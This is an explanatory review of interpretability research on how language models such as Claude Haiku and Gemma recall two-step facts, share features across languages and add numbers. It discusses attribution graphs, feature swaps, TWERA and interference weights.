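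The same kind of swap worked with features for other places, but features for places other than US states needed stronger injection before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit for the Dallas prompt. If so, the circuit may be partly specialized for states, and the result would not automatically extend to countries or provinces. A swap that needs stronger injection is also weaker evidence, because a large enough injection can force an answer that the circuit would not normally produce.

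### How constrained patching works

These experiments use constrained patching. Changing a cross-layer feature means changing many layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues avoid simply adding the altered output at each layer as the model runs, because this can count one effect twice. Part of what layer 3 normally writes may be a response to what layer 2 wrote, so altering layer 2 already alters layer 3.

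Instead, they run the model once normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the chosen features had their new activations, and run the model again with those outputs fixed. After the last layer of the range, called the intervention layer, the MLPs compute their outputs from the changed input, but the attention patterns stay as recorded in every layer.

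Suppose, with invented layer numbers, that the "Dallas" features read at layer 3, "Texas" at layer 8 and "say Austin" at layer 15, and that the intervention layer is 8. Suppressing "Dallas" changes the input to "Texas" by exactly the amount on the graph's edge, because everything between them is fixed. "Texas" will therefore weaken even if the graph describes the model badly. The real model can depart from the prediction only after layer 8. If "say Austin" also weakens and the answer changes, the experiment has confirmed a prediction that could have failed.

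Extending the range too far causes the opposite problem. With an intervention layer of 16, the outputs of "Texas" and "say Austin" would stay at their recorded values, so suppressing "Dallas" could affect the answer only through the shortcut.

Past the intervention layer, a prediction can fail because mechanisms that the graph missed overwhelm the predicted effect, or because the chain of steps in the graph does not exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence. By that standard, the answer "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than the weakening of "Texas" after they inhibited "Dallas".

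Fixed attention also limits the test. If the "Texas" features also influence which earlier words the model attends to, constrained patching will not reveal it. Ameisen and colleagues describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range so that knock-on effects appear there too. But errors can cascade as the method repeatedly converts activations into features and back, so it tests any particular edge less precisely.

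### How accurate the predictions are

The rank correlation of 0.72 from the check on 20 prompts is the best single figure for how well graphs predict interactions between features. It shows that graphs are fairly good at identifying which features affect which others. In that check, Ameisen and colleagues applied each change over three layers, starting from the layer where the feature reads its input. They ignored the sign of the effects because their measure of influence has none, so the correlation does not test whether a graph gets the direction of an effect right.

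The comparison between the 18-layer model and its local replacement is stricter. One layer after a change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. Agreement worsened with depth, much more for the sizes of the responses than for their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is that the replacement keeps normalization fixed, while in the real model it rescales the stream when something in it changes.

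Both checks average over many features, most of them unimportant to any explanation a researcher would give. The Dallas route is long by comparison, since it runs from features for the city's name to features that promote the answer, and predictions over many layers are poor on average. The published experiments succeeded anyway, probably because their test is less demanding. They perturb whole groups of features, check whether the effect goes in the right direction, and use the layer that gives the largest effect, which favours success. Ameisen and colleagues call this degree of validation "very coarse". The swap could still produce "Sacramento" even if the graph were wrong about many individual edges.

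### What the Sacramento answer leaves open

The swap shows that Haiku can use the route through a state, but not how much it relied on that route when it answered "Austin" without intervention. Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. In both models, the logit for "Austin" is 10, the sum of the contributions from the "Texas" features and the shortcut. In both, the "California" features would contribute as much to "Sacramento" as the "Texas" features do to "Austin".

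| | Mostly shortcut | Mostly two-step |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" from "Texas" features | 1 | 9 |
| "Austin" from the shortcut | 9 | 1 |
| "Austin" with "Texas" at −2 times normal | 7 | −17 |
| "Sacramento" with "California" at 8 times normal | 8 | 72 |
| Answer after the strong swap | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| "Austin" with "Texas" switched off | 9 | 1 |

The strong swap succeeds in both models, but switching "Texas" off distinguishes them, because the logit of "Austin" falls by 1 in the mostly-shortcut model and by 9 in the other. A swap at normal strength would also distinguish them, because "Sacramento" would have a logit of 1 against 9 for "Austin" in the mostly-shortcut model, and 9 against 1 in the other.

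The strength needed is only a rough guide. Ameisen and colleagues often have to use activations well beyond the normal range, and they suspect this is because their perturbations capture only part of a real mechanism. A swap that works only at high strength could therefore mean that the shortcut dominates or that the features cover only part of the two-step route.

### Swapping the entities at scale

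The Dallas swaps involve a few places. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, swapped every US state for every other in Gemma-2-2B and added three more kinds of question.

Testing so many prompts by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers automated the grouping of features with a method called probe prompting. For each traced prompt, a language model writes four or five related prompts, or probes, in a similar style. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and a sentence describing what a capital city is. The researchers measure how strongly each feature responds to each word of each probe. They then use fixed thresholds to sort the features into four roles: detectors for one word, detectors for a broader concept, features for a relation, and features that promote a particular output.

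A single prompt can mislead about what a feature does. On the original prompt, one feature in the Dallas graph is most active on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also responds to "the" and "as", and it is most active on "the" just before "capital". The pipeline labels it as a feature for saying "capital". The pipeline sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. These 458 features carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for a published human annotation that used 21 features.

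Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by taking a prompt about one entity, suppressing that entity's features and amplifying those of another. They let attention patterns change, which makes success more impressive than it would be with attention fixed. They also added the features' output directly to the residual stream at later layers, the kind of procedure that Ameisen and colleagues avoid because of double counting. Their intervention strengths are therefore not comparable with those in the Haiku experiments.

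They ran 44,596 interventions, though their conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives the count as 45,596. These cover 2,762 distinct swaps, each tried in several versions, plus controls. For each question, they could swap the features for the entity in the prompt (the city), the intermediate step (the state), the answer (the capital), or any combination of the three, which gives seven options.

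| Question about | Swaps | All three groups, fixed strength | Intermediate step only, fixed strength | Best combination, strength tuned | Random features, strength tuned | Most influential features, strength tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 31.4% | 24.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 6.7% | 63.3% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
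| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 23.5% | 9.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The 72.8% for capitals is the share of swaps for which at least one combination worked at one of the strengths tried. It measures whether a researcher can redirect the model, not the share of prompts on which Gemma uses the state. Most of the gain over 31.4% came from choosing the best combination for each pair. The controls also had fewer chances to work, with three random sets per swap and one set of influential features. Still, the gap between the combinations and the controls is far too wide for that to explain, except on paintings, where the comparison with influential features covered only 56 swaps and was inconclusive.

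The 0.7% control figure is odd, because random features succeeded in 4.6% of attempts on capitals at the fixed strength, and the best of several attempts can't succeed less often than the average attempt. The 0.7% probably reflects a difference in scoring. Both figures are far below 72.8%.

The column for the intermediate step is the most relevant to the claim about two-step recall. Amplifying the features that promote the output "Sacramento" can produce that answer without any lookup, whereas amplifying only the "California" features requires the model to find the capital itself. Amplifying only the intermediate features worked in about a quarter of the swaps between states and nearly two-thirds of those between books, but almost never for painters. The fixed strength of 20 was too high for many pairs, since the successful tuned strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Amplifying only the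 state features at tuned strengths would therefore probably succeed in more than 24.1% of swaps.

The failures show the limits of the analogy with Dallas. One swap from Vermont to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a Kansas city that is not the capital, which suggests that the group labelled "Kansas" represents places in Kansas more than the state itself. Swaps into Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked. Gemma often fails to rank those states' capitals first even without an intervention, so injecting the right state cannot be expected to produce the right capital.

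The scoring was also generous. A swap counted as a success if part of the new answer appeared anywhere in the short continuation, so "Mark" was enough for Mark Zuckerberg. In one painting swap that counted as a success, the model still mostly preferred the original painter's first name.

Removing an answer was much easier than replacing it. At the fixed strength, the labelled features suppressed the original capital in 93% of swaps, but matched random features did so in 83%. In the other three domains, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the labelled ones. If the same is true of Haiku, the disappearance of "Austin" when researchers inhibit a group is weak evidence about that group's role; its replacement with a specific other capital is much better evidence.

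Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with the human annotation of the Dallas graph by trying to make Gemma answer "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded on 40 states and the human groups on 38. Interventions with the human groups amplified an average of four features at a time, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. The best set chosen purely by influence succeeded on six states, and the human annotation with its labels shuffled succeeded on none.

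An earlier version of the influence control reached 82% with the 200 most influential features, but it used the automatic labels to decide which features to amplify for each pair. Without the labels, the figure fell to 2%. Control experiments can thus include the information they are meant to exclude. The labels seem to help mostly by showing which features to leave alone.

The well-known pair of Dallas and Oakland is also unusual, because their graphs in Gemma share more features than those of about 93% of state pairs. Of the shared features, 119 play the same role in both graphs and 29 change role, mostly features that promote "Austin" on one prompt and "Sacramento" on the other. Swapping features between such similar graphs is a favourable test, and its results probably overstate how easily features transfer between an average pair.

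### Changing the wording

The evidence on paraphrases is weaker. Birardi and Paulo describe a test with five wordings per entity and report that feature sets overlap by 29% to 47%, measured as the number of features two graphs share divided by the number in either. But they compared 1,225 pairs for US states, which is the number of ways to pair 50 states. The figures therefore seem to describe overlap between prompts about different states, and they are not good evidence that the same features persist when the wording changes.

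There is clearer evidence that wording affects whether models succeed. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions built from chains of facts, such as who is head of state of a given person's country of citizenship. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B got 51% right when the prompt was a sentence to complete and 40% when it was a question. The Dallas prompt is a sentence to complete, the easier of the two forms.

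The phrase "the state containing Dallas" also indicates that the intermediate step is a state, whereas "Dallas:" followed by a blank, after a few examples of the pattern, does not. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) use the shorter format in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* to avoid nudging models toward working step by step. A two-step result on the Dallas wording may therefore not hold for a wording that doesn't mention a state.

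### Knowing the facts without combining them

The two-step route needs both facts, so if a model doesn't know which state a town is in, or doesn't know that state's capital, a correct answer must come from a shortcut or a guess. Prompts with one unknown fact are therefore a useful check, because a two-step mechanism should fail on them. Even a model that knows both facts often fails to combine them.

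Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this failure on four tasks, one of which goes from a national park to its country to the country's capital. Among examples where Meta's Llama 3 models got each step right separately, the smallest model (1 billion parameters) got the combination wrong 72% of the time, and the largest (405 billion) got it wrong 39% of the time. Almost all the improvement came between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

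Larger recent models have the same difficulty. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning turned off. They correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-step questions from memory, although they could recall each fact separately, and no more than 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in retrieving one fact from memory and using it to retrieve the next.

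Accuracy alone doesn't reveal which route a model takes, since a shortcut can fail too. With fine-tuning, researchers can teach a model a new fact and know that it hasn't had a chance to memorize a shortcut that depends on that fact. Shi taught models new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models stated these facts correctly 97 to 100% of the time, but were right about 30% of the time on questions that required a new fact as the first step, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. A quarter to a half of their errors were the intermediate answer, such as "Japan".

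Shi then ran an experiment similar to the swap of Texas for California. At the point in the prompt where the model should represent "Japan", Shi replaced its internal state with the one it forms when it processes "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Doing this at a middle layer raised the accuracy of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. In a related test on the model before fine-tuning, inserting the right entity helped in an early or middle layer but not in a late one, presumably because the layers that use it had already run.

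The intervention worked about half the time in models that, without it, used the new fact on less than a third of the questions. Their later layers could look up the head of state once they had the country, but their earlier layers often failed to identify the country. A successful swap shows that the second step works, but not whether the model normally reaches that step through its own computation.

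How a model learned the second fact may also matter. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial facts, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The training data included every individual fact and some two-step questions. The models reliably answered new two-step questions when the second fact had been the second step of a training question. They stayed close to chance on questions whose second fact had appeared only by itself, even though they had learned that fact perfectly.

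To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took the representation of an intermediate entity from one prompt and inserted it into another. This usually spoiled the answer early in training but usually didn't later, which means the models had come to represent the entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. The remaining failures came from the upper layers. For facts learned only in isolation, these layers had learned to pass along an answer that the lower layers had already found, and had never been trained to look one up from an intermediate entity.

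Small networks trained on artificial facts may differ from commercial models. But if something similar happens in Haiku, Dallas is an easy case, because a lot of text must use the capital of Texas as the second step of an inference. The same model might know an obscure district's capital and still be unable to use it after working out which district a village is in.

### How often models take two steps

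Khandelwal and Pavlick come closest to measuring how often a model uses each route. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through the model into scores for words, as though the model had to answer at that point. If the model is working out an intermediate answer, that answer should rank near the top at some layer before the final answer does. They scored each example as 1 divided by the intermediate answer's best rank at any layer, so the score is 1 if its best rank is first and 0.1 if its best rank is tenth.

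They applied this mainly to Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, on examples where it answered each step and the combined question correctly. The scores clustered at the extremes, with 82% of examples either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and they depended heavily on the type of question. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite almost always appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared, even though the year was correct. Accuracy was only weakly related to the score, so the model can answer correctly whether or not the intermediate answer appears.

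The model's vocabulary representations partly predicted which route it would take. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input word lands close to that of the right answer, which makes an intermediate step largely unnecessary. The better this worked for a task, the less sign there was of the two-step route, and this relationship explained about 65% of the variation between tasks. Four other models gave similar results.

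The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary, which would make some two-step computations look direct. This is less of a concern because Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results from a different decoding method and from interventions. A high score also does not rule out a shortcut operating alongside the two-step computation, as in Haiku's Dallas graph. The bunching of scores at the extremes therefore does not mean that models use one route at a time.

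Other studies support each side. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that when models answer correctly, the final answer depends directly on the subject of the question, as one would expect from shortcuts. This held on two sets of two-step questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on multi-step questions look up the intermediate entities one after another, layer by layer. Simple classifiers could read each entity from the model's internal state, and the study also perturbed individual entities to measure their effects. Training on such questions evidently can produce the stepwise route, but this doesn't show that ordinary training usually does.

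For capital cities, the two-step route looks common in at least one model, since many of Patel and colleagues' Gemma graphs contained an intermediate step. Birardi and Paulo's state-only swaps show that Gemma can also turn an injected state into a capital, though at a fixed strength this worked for only about a quarter of pairs. Neither result shows how much each route contributes to an ordinary correct answer.

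Lindsey and colleagues give no such count for Haiku, and Llama's behaviour on films and directors shows that guessing one from the Dallas prompt would be risky. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" and "the birth year of the director of Cape Fear" have the same logical form, but a model may take the intermediate step in one and skip it in the other. To find out how often Haiku recalls facts in two steps, researchers would need to sample questions across relations, switch off the intermediate features at normal strength, and record how much support for each correct answer remains.

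## Looking for one mechanism across many prompts: shared features and global weights

Counting the graphs that contain an intermediate step does not show whether the prompts share one mechanism. Researchers have tried two ways to find out. One is to trace several prompts and compare the features in their graphs. The other is to read the connections between features from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every input.

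### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt *The opposite of "small" is "* and its translations into French and Chinese. Haiku completed each with a word for "large" in the right language, and the three graphs looked much alike. Features for smallness and antonyms lead to features that promote words for "large". The smallness and antonym features respond to text in many languages. Other features detect the language of the text and steer the output toward a word in that language.

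They counted 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, because a feature can be active on a prompt and still have too little influence on the answer to remain after pruning. Most of the features were therefore active in all three languages, but their importance varied quite a bit from one language to another.

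Neither number measures how much of the whole computation the three prompts share. The count of 27 includes only features that looked multilingual, so it leaves out the language-specific parts of the graphs. Overlap counts also fall as researchers add prompts. If every feature were active on a random 90% of prompts, about 73% of features would be active on every prompt in a set of three, but only 28% on every prompt in a set of twelve. Reporting the share of prompts on which each feature is active would be more informative.

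The swapping experiments are stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues treated the task as having three parts, which were an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. To change the operation, they suppressed the antonym features on each of the three original prompts and inserted synonym features collected from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the appropriate language each time. To change the operand, they replaced the size features on the word for "small" with heat-related features from an English prompt about "hot", and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language. When they replaced the early features that detect the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

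Features collected from English text changed Haiku's answer to the Chinese question, though they should have had little effect if Haiku handled that question with separate Chinese machinery. This supports a common mechanism for these parts of the task, at least across three translations of one question. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as on the prompt they came from before the answer changed, and the published result uses six times. This threshold was fairly consistent across the languages, which suggests that the English-derived features fit the French and Chinese computations about as well as the English one. But as with the swaps between Texas and California, such unnaturally strong injections don't show how much an ordinary answer depends on the shared mechanism.

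All three graphs also have a gap in the middle, because the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs cannot show. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method. The multilingual "say large" features tend to have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, so those languages depend more on language-specific output features.

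To see whether the pattern extends beyond antonyms, they took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to a language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This sample is far broader than three prompts, but the comparison shows only that the same features are active, not whether they connect to each other in the same way.

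Studies of other models have also found representations shared across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and on Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and found features for abstract grammatical concepts that many languages share. When they removed only the multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers that identify these concepts fell to near chance in every language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether the sharing comes from the dominance of English in training data. It reports shared representations and consistent circuits even in models trained without English or any other dominant language. In those models, a small set of features in the final layers determined the output language.

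### Why matching features undercounts

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether one feature does the same job across prompts. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say *during*" feature would be. Every feature they examined was active on only some of the prompts.

In feature splitting, a transcoder learns many narrow features where a researcher would expect one broad one. For example, it may learn one feature for "during" before a historical period and another for "during" before a medical procedure. In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, and the general feature no longer activates on them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A researcher who traced one prompt about Chicago and another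 about New York could find different features in the two graphs even if the model treats the cities identically.

Larger transcoders made the features narrower still. A smaller one might help, but it would capture less of the model's computation. So a transcoder that reproduces the model more accurately can make it harder to see that two prompts share a mechanism.

In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe work by the interpretability company Goodfire on GPT-2, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. One feature in the graph was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Another promoted larger numbers whatever the year was. A graph for 1750 would presumably contain different features tied to particular years, and they suggest that a family of graphs over many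 inputs would give a more global view of the circuit.

Supernodes are the usual remedy, but their labels can match across prompts even when most of their features differ. For example, a "say *during*" supernode might contain features 1, 2 and 3 on one prompt and features 3, 4 and 5 on another, so the two share only one feature of five. Because of splitting, matching individual features understates what the prompts have in common, but matching labels can overstate it because the researcher chose both groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically and found that no method covered the range of groupings they needed.

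A fixed rule for forming groups would at least treat every prompt alike. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) uses a rule that sorts features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. This is an early version of the method that Birardi and Paulo later tested on swaps between states. On Gemma-2-2B, the groups were more coherent than groups formed by geometric similarity, with an average similarity between the features' activation patterns of 0.76, compared with 0.13. When Birardi replaced one entity in a prompt with another, 64% of features carried over, mostly ones in early layers (layer 6 on average). Features that promote a specific output tend not to carry over, and these were at layer 16 on average.

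The rule itself was tied to English, however. When Birardi applied it to the French antonym prompt with English probes, it produced no valid groups. Adding French probes helped, but Birardi still calls the prototype unreliable in multilingual settings. A comparison can therefore come out negative because the tool for grouping features doesn't transfer, so this failure is little evidence about whether Gemma shares features between the languages.

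### The cost of reading graphs

Comparisons like these need many graphs. Birardi quotes two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher, so reading 100 graphs would take five weeks of full-time work. This probably explains why so many published comparisons involve two or three prompts.

Patel and colleagues automate most of that work. A language model, GPT-5 mini, first writes a short description of each feature, using five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups and assigns the rest in batches of 50. Finally, it merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. Even a graph with about 585 features costs about 60 cents to process.

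They used two tests to score the results against the human annotations of 15 graphs. In the feature test, a language model reads a group's description and must pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to that group. In the text test, it must pick the five passages out of ten that activate a feature in the group.

| Groups | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
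| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

The automatic groups did much better than the manual ones on the feature test, but that test favours them because both it and the automatic method use written descriptions of features. A person grouping features also considers where they are active and what they connect to. On the text test, which is fairer, the automatic and manual groups did about equally well. Neither test shows whether a group plays the role its name suggests, and finding out requires a perturbation experiment.

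The method ignores each feature's layer and token position and the connections between features. Patel and colleagues tried it on only one model, with one language model as the annotator. Its labels were too coarse for arithmetic, which depends on distinctions such as the one between "numbers ending in 6" and "numbers near 36". Because the method groups the features of each graph separately, the same step can get different names or boundaries in two graphs. Counting the graphs that contain a "Texas" group is easy, but deciding whether a "rivers" group on one prompt matches a "waterways" group on another still takes judgement.

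They also used the method to search for new behaviour. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a second language model rate how interesting each was, and reviewed the top ten by hand. Two seemed worth describing. In one, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained several river features although the text doesn't mention water. This is an easy way to find candidates for further study.

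### Weights that hold on every prompt

The alternative is to study the transcoder directly. Each edge between features in a graph is an activation multiplied by a connection strength. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* showed that this strength is the same on every prompt when the two features are at the same token, so researchers can calculate it without running any prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight.

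A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its virtual weight has to add up everything it writes before the target reads. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

V = (sum of the vectors that s writes at each layer before t reads) · (the vector with which t reads)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose s writes (1, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 1) at the next, and t reads with (0.4, 0.2). The written vectors add up to (1.5, 1), so V = 1.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Whenever s has an activation of 5, it adds 4 to the input of t by this route, whatever the prompt is about.

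Interference makes these weights hard to interpret. Without it, they would answer the question of generality directly, because a strong connection would hold for every prompt. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a transcoder has features, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another. As a result, most pairs of features have some connection, even if the model doesn't use it. Two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight that never affects anything.

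Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model and found that many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text. Some of these pairs might co-occur in rarer text, but most of a list of the largest weights would be useless as a description of how the model works.

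Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding this problem was the main reason their team at Anthropic began studying attribution graphs. A graph includes only active features, so it can't show a connection between features that never occur together. They also trained small artificial networks in which they knew which connections were useful. When they trained the same network twice from different random starting points, the useful connections were positive in both copies, but the interference connections in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

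*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then found the same thing in a real language model with one layer. The largest connection from the word fragment "IN" to the model's output promotes "utions". That fragment never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

### Correcting for features that never occur together

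Ameisen and colleagues' correction uses data on which features are active together. Let a_s and a_t be the activations of the source and the target at one token. There, the source contributes a_s · V to the target through the residual stream. To find the typical contribution, one can average this over many tokens, giving more weight to the tokens where the target is more active:

average = E[a_t · a_s · V] / E[a_t]

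E means the average over all tokens. Since V is a constant, it can come out of the average, which leaves

TWERA = V · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. It is roughly the average of the direct connections across a very large number of attribution graphs. Weighting by the target's activation reduces the influence of tokens where the target is only weakly active, which is useful because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning.

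In an invented example, the target is a "say a game name" feature that is active on only three tokens in a sample of text. Its activations are 4, 4 and 2, which total 10.

| Source feature | V | Source activation on the three tokens | E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t] | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.5 | 3, 2, 0 | (12 + 8 + 0) / 10 = 2 | 1.0 |
| Arabic text | 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English prose | 0.15 | 10, 10, 10 | (40 + 40 + 20) / 10 = 10 | 1.5 |
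| Cookery | −2.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Arabic feature has the strongest positive virtual weight to the target, but TWERA correctly sets that connection to zero. TWERA instead ranks the English prose feature first, despite its tiny virtual weight, because that feature is strongly active nearly everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in real data, where many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. They conclude that the correction changes which connections look important as well as removing interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly objects that TWERA depends on the text used to measure which features occur together, so it no longer describes the weights alone. Measuring it on computer code would give different "global" connections from measuring it on news articles.

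The cookery feature's strong negative weight keeps the target off whenever the cookery feature is on. This inhibition might be useful to the model, but because the two features are never active together, TWERA gives the connection a value of zero. The same would happen to any feature that reliably switches off Haiku's "can't answer" features. Turner and colleagues describe a case where inhibition mattered most, a feature in their small model that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive connections, from token positions, were misleading because another route cancelled them out. The more important negative connections, from other kinds of blank space, stop the feature from becoming active in the wrong places.

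TWERA also leaves out attention, because it covers only contributions that stay at one token position. In the Dallas example, if the "Texas" features are active at the word "Dallas" and the "say Austin" features at the end of the prompt, attention has to connect them, and TWERA does not count that connection. One could calculate a separate virtual weight for every attention head, but these weights would not capture when each head attends to which token, and they would leave out paths through several heads.

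Better filters may not be enough to produce a sparse description. Turner and colleagues used a more direct measure of how much each connection in their one-layer model changes its output. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But writing out every connection between features, tokens and outputs had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights, and in a random sample of these, nearly half helped the model's predictions on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take only 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, almost three times the original number of parameters. They suspect that no way of scoring the weights would do much better, and that a sparser description would require different features.

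An accurate list of the transcoder's weights might also misdescribe the model. Dearstyne, Maher and colleagues tested a small network that computes logical functions in a known way in their LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They report that the cross-layer transcoder rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, which it can do because a feature that reads at an early layer can write directly to all later layers. In a language model, the same tendency would make a two-step computation look like a collection of shortcuts on every prompt.

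### Two-digit addition

Global weights have worked best on arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues began with a single graph of Haiku answering the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku computes the answer by several routes in parallel. One estimates the sum, using features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" and "a sum near 92". Another finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together give 95.

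Perturbing the features on this prompt mostly confirmed the graph. Inhibiting the features for the last digit of either number disrupted the last-digit route and left the rough estimate mostly intact. When the feature for a first number ending in 6 was suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, the answer one would get if both numbers ended in 9. But the researchers warn against reading too much into this, since suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict.

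Then they ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of this form, with each number between 0 and 99, and recorded which features were active at the "=" sign, without tracing a graph for each prompt. For each feature, they drew a grid with one number along each side and marked the problems on which the feature was active. The grid shows every problem in this set that activates the feature, so there is no need to guess from examples. A feature for sums near 92 produces a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits produces a regular pattern of dots.

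The grids showed that the researchers had mislabelled some features after reading passages of ordinary text. They had thought the 6 + 9 feature responded to any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next in those passages. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, including 37 + 58, while one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 should be active on only 200. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing rough-magnitude features of different widths, and features that respond to a few particular numbers from those that only seem to because the numbers are common in the text. They ask how much worse such errors must be for features related to refusals, where nobody can list every possible input.

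Features like 6 + 9 exist because no feature can detect a particular sum in one step from the separate numbers. A feature's input at the "=" sign is the total of what arrives from the first number and what arrives from the second. Suppose a single feature were active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs on those two problems add up to the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four parts. If both inputs in the first pair exceed the feature's threshold, at least one in the second pair must too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Some intermediate features therefore have to respond to combinations of numbers first. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup-table features because they act like entries in a memorized addition table.

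The researchers then looked at the virtual weights between these features, keeping only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems. This removes most interference without TWERA because it excludes features unrelated to addition, such as those for Arabic text or cookery. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from both the 6 + 9 feature and a 7 + 8 feature, and the graph of 36 + 59 could not have shown the second connection. The researchers found similar but less precise families of features in the 18-layer model, where 2,931 features were prominent during addition. That model gets 98.6% of the problems right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

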